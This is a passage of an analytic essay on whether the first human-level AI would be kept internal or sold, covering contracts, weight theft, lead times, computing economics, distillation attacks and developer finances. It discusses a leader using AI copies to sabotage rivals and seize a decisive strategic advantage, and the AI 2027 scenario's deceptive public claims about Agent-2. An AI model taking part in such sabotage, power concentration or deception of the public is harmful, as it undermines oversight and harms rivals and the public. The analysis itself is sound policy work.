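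A single project might also start a conflict. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a drive for superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, as Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports. Hendrycks, Schmidt (who used to run Google) and Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a bid for exclusive control would provoke rivals, who could sabotage the project before it succeeded. According to Fortune (2025), they instead proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and sketches a treaty under which several countries would build the system together.

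The need for government money is a weaker argument for a state project than it used to be. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP, or about $100 billion today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about $700 billion in 2026. A government that wanted the largest computers quickly would have to use these companies' machines.

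Timing also makes the government less likely to hold the first human-level AI. Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* In October 2025 their median launch date was 22 November 2027, and a year later it was 19 February 2028, with about 90 people answering each time. A project that began in February 2028 would have less than three years before the median date for the first general system. The government would have more time to catch up if AGI took longer, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed Aschenbrenner's expectation that AGI would arrive by 2027.

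The politics could change faster than these forecasts suggest. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already opposed public ownership in June, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) demanded it in October.

### Partners with rights to the system

The organisation that trains a human-level system may already have promised it to someone else. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which first invested in 2019, is the best-known case. Under the early terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI could therefore have denied its largest partner access to later technology by declaring AGI. Press reports in December 2024 described a later agreement that defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems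 could generate about $100 billion in profit.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the clause in October 2025. The new version required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and it let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which included models intended only for internal use, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The agreement therefore gave OpenAI a possible reason to keep a human-level system off the market. If OpenAI used the system only internally, Microsoft could lose its rights to it once the panel verified AGI, instead of keeping them until 2032.

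In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress. This fits Brockman's remark in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

Most partners have weaker claims. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and run its models in their data centres, but a shareholder is entitled to a share of the profits, not to the weights. A cloud company doesn't gain the right to use a model by storing it, though it could still switch off the machines.

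### Theft of the weights

Somebody could also steal the system by copying its weights. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in under half an hour.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure such a system, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. This is a strong claim, and outsiders can rarely check it. Aschenbrenner also doubts that companies are on course to keep out even North Korea.

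A thief would need chips to run the model. A criminal group might run a few copies and a state could run thousands, though export controls would leave China running fewer than the American developer. The stolen copy would also become outdated as the developer improved the original. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn the methods used to build the model, and Aschenbrenner worries about theft of the methods as much as theft of the weights.

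Merging developers into one project would not clearly prevent theft. Forethought notes that one project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government help. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the means to steal the AI and would have an even stronger motive.

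A theft might stay hidden for months. The developer, believing that it alone had the system, might keep it from customers while a foreign government was using it.

### How long would the first holder be alone?

Leads among frontier developers have been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected them to fall a couple of years behind.

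These figures describe released models, so they are only indirect evidence of what developers have in house. Suppose two companies are seven weeks apart and each keeps a new model in house for four months before releasing it. By the time the first company put a human-level system on sale, the second would have had its own for more than two months, though the first would still seem to the public to be the only company with one.

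Open-weight models might take longer to match a system that its developer kept inside. Their lag is measured from the closed model's release, so in this example people would get an open equivalent about eight months after the developer first used the system internally. If the developer never released it, the wait would probably be longer still, because nobody could distil from it.

Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated how long the first AGI will have been online, in historians' later judgment, before the public learns of it. In October 2025 the median answer from 65 people was 1,334 hours, about eight weeks, with a range from 11 days to nearly eight months. Like the questions about companies, this one is speculative and drew few forecasters, but it shows that these forecasters expected a fairly short period of secrecy.

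A short lead could still matter a great deal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. He thought this depended on how the lead compared with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anybody else began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it together. If it lasted months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

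Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly.

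A seven-week lead can therefore mean very different things. Suppose the leader does research faster as soon as it has a human-level system, while the runner-up continues at the old pace until it has one too.

| Speed-up of the leader's research | Leader's progress in seven weeks, measured at the old pace |
|---|---|
| None | 7 weeks |
| 3 times | 21 weeks |
| 10 times | 16 months |
| 50 times | nearly 7 years |

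With a threefold speed-up, the leader would gain between 5 and 6 points on Epoch AI's index before its rival also speeds up. That lead would be commercially valuable but would not let the leader dominate the world. With a fiftyfold speed-up, the rival would be as far behind as a developer from 2019 is today. Researchers disagree about the size of the speed-up because even fast AI systems must wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

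An advantage in intelligence also takes time to become power over other people. Factories and weapons take months or years to build, and rivals who noticed could respond. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, and Bostrom thought it might have had a decisive advantage in those years. It did not use the bomb to take control of the world. A company's leaders might be equally restrained, but unlike the United States with its bombs, they could put thousands of copies of the AI to work on keeping rivals behind, for instance by sabotaging their computers.

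Governments could limit the lead by law. Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It also proposes that the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) of its strongest one. Training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, and on the low estimate algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective computation grows about fifteenfold. At that pace, a tenfold gap equals about ten months of progress. If progress became ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to about one month, so the leader would have to share its models much sooner, at a time when a lead would be more dangerous.

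## Why might its developer keep it for internal use?

The developer of a human-level AI could sell access to it or use it to build something better. The argument that it would keep the system for itself has four premises:

1. A human-level system can do AI research.
2. That research is worth more to the developer than customers would pay for the same computing time.
3. Computing power is scarce, so chips that serve customers are unavailable for research.
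4. Selling access helps the developer's rivals.

If all four are true, the developer seems to do better by keeping the system inside.

A human-level system could do AI research almost by definition, because the work is mostly reading, thinking and writing code. But it might be better at programming than at science. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Fifteen of them distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A system that ran experiments well but chose them badly would be less useful for its developer's own research than its coding ability suggested.

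Stix and colleagues emphasise the value of the research the AI could do. AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most expensive workers. With AI that could replace them, a company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Stix and colleagues argue that the revenue from selling access "may quickly pale in comparison".

### The value of a chip-hour

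The developer pays for its chips whether they serve customers or do research, so their cost doesn't affect the choice. It should keep a chip-hour inside if

marginal value in research > price outside.

The marginal value is what one more chip-hour adds to the developer's research, given the chips already working on it. The outside price is what customers would pay for the work the model does in that hour.

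A scientist who used to work at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues his rough guess that $100,000 of computing for research might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. At $2 an hour, $100,000 rents an H100 for 50,000 hours, or about six H100s for a year. If those six chips did the work of one researcher paid $1 million, each chip-hour would save the company $20 in salary.

That is ten times the rental price, but customers pay for the model's output, which can sell for much more than the chips rent for. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected the spending and revenue of a leading AI company up to 2027. Its figures imply that each dollar of computing used to serve customers brought in a little over $2 in 2024 and would bring in about $7 in 2027. Using the computing for research would still be worth more, at $10 per dollar, but the margin is small and the $10 figure is one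 person's guess.

Saving on salaries also can't justify using many chips. A company with 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each could replace them all with $100 million of computing, which is 0.2% of what OpenAI expects to spend on computing in 2026. Further copies of the AI would save no more salaries. They would be worth running only if they sped up research by enough to be worth more than the customers the company gave up.

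### Falling returns and a split

Each extra researcher speeds up research less than the one before. Researchers try the best ideas first, which leaves worse ones for later, and they compete for the same chips to run their experiments. Suppose that when AI researchers use 1% of a developer's chips, the next dollar of computing spent on them is worth $10, and this value halves each time their share doubles.

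| Share of chips running AI researchers | Value of the next $1 spent on them |
|---|---|
| 1% | $10 |
| 2% | $5 |
| 4% | $2.50 |
| 8% | $1.25 |
| 100% | $0.10 |

If customers pay $2.50 for each dollar of computing, the developer should give AI researchers 4% of its chips and sell computing on the rest. If customers pay $5, it should give the researchers 2%. Giving them all the chips when customers pay $2.50 would make sense only if a dollar of computing were worth $250 to the developer when the researchers had 1% of the chips.

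The best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Alexander, April 2025), also assumes steeply falling returns to research labour. In the story, published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a fictional American developer named OpenBrain automates its own research. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. All this labour makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before.

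The table leaves out experiments, which also need chips. Once researchers are plentiful, the chips to test their ideas become the scarce resource, so a chip-hour spent on experiments becomes more valuable. Dean, whose forecast supplements the scenario, expects most of the growth in internal use to come from experiments.

| Use of the leading company's computing | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
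| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

Dean keeps AI researchers at 6% of the company's computing because running more of them would leave too few chips for experiments. The customers' share falls by more than half, but the company's total computing grows from 250,000 H100-equivalents to 15 million, so the amount serving customers rises from about 80,000 to about 2 million. Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess. Although he assumes a very large acceleration in research, he expects the company to run a much larger business selling AI than it did in 2024.

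A developer would use all its chips internally only if even its least useful hour of research were worth more to it than any customer would pay for that hour. This condition is hard to meet, because the developer would sell the first hours to the customers willing to pay most. A drug company, for example, might pay a great deal for a few thousand hours. One researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that AI companies have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI", and so have a lot to gain by trading with people who know those fields.

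The developer would also have to be unable to get more chips. If it could rent as many as it liked at $2 an hour, it could do all the research that was worth the money and still serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic used only a small fraction of them. A company with a human-level system could in principle outbid other users for the rest, but many chips are committed under long contracts, and a sudden rush to rent them would raise the price.

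SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer SpaceXAI, rents some of its computing to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At current prices, SpaceX seems to prefer the rent to what its own researchers could do with those chips. It might decide differently if it had a human-level system to run on them.

Finally, a developer that kept the system for internal use would need another source of money. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Stix and colleagues cite, has announced that its first and only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it would presumably not sell any human-level system it built on the way. Larger developers would find this harder because they depend more on revenue.

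### Helping rivals

The danger of helping rivals is a stronger reason to keep the system entirely internal than a shortage of chips is. A developer can divide its chips between research and customers in any proportion, so a shortage doesn't have to stop it from selling some access. It has less control over how much it helps its rivals, because once it sells the system to the public, a rival can buy access too, perhaps under another name. If the total loss from exposing the system is larger than the total profit from selling it, the developer should sell nothing, even if it has chips to spare.

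In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the independent researcher Ashwin Acharya question why a company would give competitors the same tools that could speed up its own research. They argue that the closer AI comes to human level at technical work, the more a company gains by keeping it internal. They think the gap between internal and public systems could widen and that some important systems may never be released.

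They also mention that Google's engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. This is weak evidence for their argument, because an assistant built around Google's private code would be of limited use to outsiders, and Google would have reason to withhold it even if the company had no rivals in AI.

Stix and colleagues describe the race to AGI as "winner takes all". If AI does the research, the leading company can use its AI to extend its lead. It would then benefit from cutting off competitors' access to its best systems, and even from hiding how good they are. But the International AI Safety Report, which they cite for the phrase, applies it to market share. A model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so the company with the best model can serve many customers and capture the market before others catch up, which is a reason to sell early. The case for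 withholding depends on research gains building on each other quickly enough to matter more than market share.

The value of withholding the system also depends on how far behind the rivals are. A company seven weeks ahead can deny its nearest rival only seven weeks' use of the system, because after that the rival has its own. Withholding is most valuable when the lead is long or when research speeds up so much that seven weeks bring what would otherwise be years of progress.

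### Distillation

Rivals with access could also distil the system, training their own models on its answers to get a cheap, though usually weaker, copy.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is not many for a busy programmer, which may help explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

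Developers probably lose a lot of money when rivals copy their models, though the public evidence is thin. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites one unnamed person who knew of American officials' findings and said they put the lost profit at billions of dollars a year. The loss could be greater for a human-level system, because a rival that copied it could use the copy to improve its own models.

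Developers can make copying harder without taking a model off sale. OpenAI hides the full reasoning its models produce before answering, because this reasoning is particularly useful for training a copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

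This is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but it protects only the reasoning. Customers still have to see the answers, and a rival can train on those without even opening an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying records of other people's conversations with the models. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy.

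A developer that wanted to rule out distillation, in which others train a copy on a model's outputs, would have to withhold the model from the public. OpenAI has so far preferred to add safeguards to the models it sells, which suggests it still expects to earn more from sales than it loses to copying. A human-level system could change that calculation. The company would also have a respectable public reason to withhold such a system, because it warns that a copy might help with cyberattacks that the original would refuse to assist. Keeping the system internal could therefore serve both safety and profit, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had mattered more.

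### Selling a weaker model

A developer can also distil its own best model by training a smaller one on its output, then sell the smaller model and keep the best one for its own staff. Anthropic notes that frontier developers routinely make smaller, cheaper versions of their models for customers in this way. Field and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who expects companies to withhold their largest models because they are uneconomical to serve and rivals could distil them.

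A smaller model can earn more from the same chips than the developer's best model. If it costs a tenth as much to run and customers pay a third as much for its work, each chip-hour earns more than three times as much. By the decision rule, the developer should then use more of its chips to serve customers, while keeping its best model for internal use.

If the developer sells a weaker model instead, rivals can still distil it, but they learn less. Choosing how weak to make it is difficult, because a model that is too good helps rivals nearly as much as the original would, and customers will buy from somebody else if it is too weak.

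### OpenBrain's choices

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain deals with this difficulty by holding back its best models until competitors threaten its sales.

| Model | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with no AI help | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 1.5 times, later 2 times | Early 2026, after rivals match OpenBrain's previous public model |
| Agent-2 | 3 times | Still unreleased in May 2027 |
| Agent-3 | 4 times, later 10 times | Only a weaker version, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 |

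In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells people that Agent-2 is too dangerous to release, but it actually wants to concentrate on its own research. According to a footnote, this reverses what safety researchers had meant. They worried about AI that can automate AI research mainly because a company might use it internally and move too fast for anyone to make it safe. OpenBrain uses that ability as a reason to keep the public uninformed.

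In July 2027, other American companies release models nearly as good as the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. In response, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and starts selling Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

In this scenario, people can buy something close to human-level AI about four months after OpenBrain starts using Agent-3 internally. They can't buy Agent-3 itself, which by June has made OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast. Before AI took over the research, progress came about equally from better algorithms and more computing. The growth in computing has not sped up, so overall progress is only about five times as fast as it would have been. The scenario therefore supports a forecast of a large gap between internal and public AI much better than a forecast that human-level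 AI would stay off the market.

The story in AI 2027 is also only one possible course of events. AI 2027 says its chapters on 2027 are much less certain than those on 2025 and 2026, and that progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. A July 2025 update moved the median date for a superhuman coder, the milestone Agent-3 reaches, a year and a half later. The story also gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, and a company with a shorter lead would have less time before it had to release something.

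### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching the academic literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. They found the other ten through professional contacts and earlier interviewees, whom they asked to suggest others who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree.

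Of the 25 people interviewed, seven worked at frontier developers, four others had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One question was whether, if AI could significantly speed up AI research, organisations would deploy such models or keep them internal, and what they would use the models for.

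Field read the transcripts and sorted the arguments into themes. To classify each person's overall position, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and had it choose among four codes: no clear position, expects internal use, uncertain or conditional, and expects public release.

| Position | People | Share of the 20 with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expects internal use | 10 | 50% |
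| Conditional or mixed | 6 | 30% |
| Expects public release | 4 | 20% |
| No clear answer | 5 | – |

Three of the six people with mixed views thought the outcome would differ between companies. Meta, for example, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

The most common reason given for internal use was preserving a competitive advantage, which came up in 12 transcripts. Limited computing power came up in 10, and security or the fear that the technology would spread came up in 6. These counts cover every transcript that mentions the reason, including any in which the person expected a release. Reasons for release were also common. Financial pressure came up in 10 transcripts, and in 7 transcripts people suggested that governments might stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves.

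The paper's abstract gives a higher figure than the table, with 17 of the 25 people expecting AI with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments". Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. The ten clear answers and six mixed ones add up to only 16, so at least one of the 17 must be someone Claude coded as expecting public release or having no clear position.

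The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two figures. Someone who expects companies to sell weak models and keep strong ones has a mixed view of release, but would agree that companies will increasingly keep their best systems for themselves. The abstract also counts use by governments. The 17 are therefore better evidence for a growing gap between internal and public models than for exclusive internal use. The figure of 10 is safer to quote for exclusive internal use, though even those ten may not all have meant what Meta means by "internal". The interviewees generally used the word for models withheld from public or commercial release, which a government agency might still be able to use.

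The sample is small and far from random. Even if the 20 people with clear answers had been a random sample of AI researchers, the share of all researchers who expect internal use could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Most of those invited did not take part, and the search terms were more likely to find people already interested in AI that improves itself. Some of the professional contacts came through a training programme for AI safety research, whose members may worry about secrecy more than most. Only one person developed the themes, so we don't know whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Executives and boards would decide whether to keep the AI for internal use, and few of the interviewees would be among them.

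Field and colleagues also asked about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which is a less demanding standard than human-level AI. A coding assistant already on sale would arguably qualify, and so would a system that could run a whole laboratory by itself. Two people who agree about a company's incentives could therefore give opposite answers if they had different systems in mind.

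## Why might its developer sell it quickly?

A developer that keeps its best system inside still has bills to pay and rivals building their own systems, and both push it towards an early sale. Financial pressure was one of the most common reasons that the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues gave for expecting a release.

### Paying the bills

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for computing with customers' and investors' money, but Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Its 2025 figures below are audited but its 2026 figures are not, because American rules require a company selling shares to have its annual accounts audited, but not its quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaked documents and press reports of what it told investors. The 2025 figures are from Reuters'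 *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) and Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The 2026 figures are from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion (audited) | $13.1 billion (leaked) |
| Operating loss, 2025 | about $8 billion (audited) | $20.9 billion (leaked) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (unaudited) | about $10 billion (press reports) |
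| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion (unaudited) | $10.9 billion (press reports) |

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. Cash burn, the amount by which cash paid out exceeds cash received, can be much smaller, partly because these companies pay staff in shares. In the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but burned only $3.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026).

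OpenAI's cash burn has since risen sharply. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In February, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion and $57 billion for those years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The two-year total has barely changed, but OpenAI needs much of the money a year earlier.

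The new forecast also assumes that revenue will triple in 2027, to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at about $35 billion, OpenAI would have $70 billion less to pay its bills, nearly as much as the $73 billion in cash and securities it held after the first quarter, though it would save something on serving customers. Investors may not make up the difference. OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion or more this autumn, but it cut the target to at most $20 billion after AI shares fell and had received about $11 billion by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A company in this position would find it hard to leave its best product unsold for long.

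Anthropic could wait much longer. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its stock market listing then raised $91.6 billion for the company, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), and it sold another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That totals about $249 billion. Its third-quarter costs were about $17.5 billion, so it could keep spending at that rate for more than three years even with no revenue.

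But Anthropic's spending will grow. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that the company has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that it must pay for the contracts it cannot cancel even if it does not use the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that a developer that bought computing for tenfold annual growth but grew only fivefold would go bankrupt.

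Anthropic's new shareholders could not order a release, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. But a falling share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that "there might be good reasons to be a private company", and pointed to progress on AI that improves itself.

### How Anthropic divides its chips

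Anthropic says in its prospectus that it treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it does not disclose how it decides the split between research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 44% of the computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, though customers wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply.

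Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7 of revenue, so it seems to have given up a lot of sales to do research. But it lost less than that for each dollar it spent on research instead, because the customers it turned away would probably have paid less than the average and because partner fees and marketing took 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. Some research also doesn't reduce sales. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Anthropic was using most of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier data centre to serve customers, and ran training on some of them in the evening, when demand fell.

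These figures support the argument that research can be worth more to a developer than many of its possible sales. They are weak evidence that a developer would keep a finished system to itself, because Anthropic kept selling its models throughout, and much of its research was meant to produce better models to sell.

### Losing customers to a rival

A developer that keeps its system inside loses the chance to be the only seller once a rival sells an equally good one. If it still doesn't sell the system, it may lose its existing customers. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can reduce their spending or leave at any time.

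Anthropic's third quarter may show how quickly a weaker product can slow a developer's growth. Its revenue grew by about 140% in the second quarter but by only 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' in practical use, though he mentions that summer may also have reduced demand. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in the quarter, so the weaker product did not drive most customers away.

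Competition also seems to have shortened how long developers keep models inside. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them. They expect this to reverse if one company gets solidly ahead, perhaps because its AI is speeding up its research.

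### A two-month lead

Suppose a developer has a human-level system two months before its nearest rival and already sells $6 billion of AI a month. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's sales at the end of October a little higher, at a rate of $81 billion a year. Suppose also that the new system would raise the developer's sales by half, or $3 billion a month, and that the developer would keep two-thirds of this after the costs of serving and finding customers, as Anthropic did in the first half of the year. Waiting two months to sell the system would then cost the developer $4 billion in profit.

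In return, the developer gets two months of exclusive use, which frees the chips that would have served new customers and stops the rival from using the system in its own research. Suppose the freed chips add 0.2 months of ordinary progress to each month of the developer's research, and access would have added 0.3 months to each month of the rival's. By waiting, the developer extends its lead by

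2 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 month.

If a month's lead with the next model is also worth $2 billion, the developer gives up $4 billion to gain $2 billion, so it should sell. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Cost of waiting | Gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $4 billion | $2 billion | Sell |
| Access would double the rival's research speed | $4 billion | $4.8 billion | Wait |
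| A month's lead is worth three times as much with the next model | $4 billion | $6 billion | Wait |
| The developer has so few chips that the system adds only 10% to sales for now | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| The rival catches up three times as fast once it has its own system | $4 billion | $0.7 billion | Sell |

The last row weakens the usual argument for secrecy. If human-level AI makes research three times as fast, the rival gets the same speed-up two months later and can then make a month of ordinary progress in ten days.

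Extending the lead from two months to six would not by itself change the answer, because both the cost and the gain would triple. It would change the answer if research gains compounded, so that the sixth month of exclusive use added much more than the first. Each extra month could also be worth far more than $2 billion if a long enough lead let the developer dominate the market permanently.

The developer also has to guess how long its lead will last. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks, and a rival may be closer than it looks. If the rival launched after one month and the developer needed another month to prepare its own release, the rival would have the market to itself for that second month. If customers accounting for a quarter of the developer's existing sales moved to the rival, the developer would lose $1.5 billion of revenue a month, on top of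 the extra sales it had given up by waiting.

### Is the money in research or in everybody else's work?

The value of a month of sales depends on what customers would do with human-level AI. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that such a system would create far more value doing ordinary work throughout the economy than doing research.

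American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute only about a fifth of this growth to research, with private research and development contributing 0.2 percentage points and public research about as much. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a machine that can do any job has a much larger market outside the laboratory.

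A company that does research also captures only part of the benefit, because others copy what it discovers. Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI could take over research before it could do most other jobs. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's work required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most office jobs too.

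AI research might be an exception, since better AI can do more AI research. Erdil and Barnett think that a shortage of computing for experiments would probably stop this loop. How soon depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model that gives the two inputs equal weight,

speed of progress = (½*L*ᵖ + ½*E*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (σ − 1)/σ.

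*L* is research labour and *E* is computing for experiments, both measured against today's level, so the speed is 1 today. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and machines in American manufacturing. If σ were also 0.7 in AI research and *E* stayed at 1, more labour would have these effects:

| Research labour | Speed with σ = 0.7 | Speed with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
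| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | No limit |

If σ is 0.7, even an infinite number of AI researchers could make progress only five times as fast, but if σ is 1, there is no limit to the speedup. Erdil and Barnett call a runaway loop unlikely, but they don't rule it out because, they say, nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

People who expect research gains to compound reply that averages for the whole economy are a poor guide to what an AI company would do first. Such a company knows more about AI research than about any other job, and it has years of its own code and experiments to train on. It can also accept many bad ideas to get a few good ones, while a hospital can't accept many failed surgeries. Better AI could design better chips, which would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, although factories would still have to make them.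 Some research could also bring a country military power out of proportion to its effect on economic growth.

According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Erdil and Barnett also wrote when AI was much worse at programming. Their observation that coding tools had not greatly accelerated science was fair in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about a human-level system.

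If Erdil and Barnett are right, a developer has a strong reason to sell early. It could try to do the world's legal work or accounting itself, but it would need the clients, records and licences that other firms already have. Selling those firms access would be quicker. But a developer that expected its progress to compound could still wait, even if it agreed that most of the value lies in broad automation. It would give up sales now in the hope of selling a much stronger system a year later and taking more of the same market. This works only if rivals do not take the market during that year.

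### Leaks, credit and learning from users

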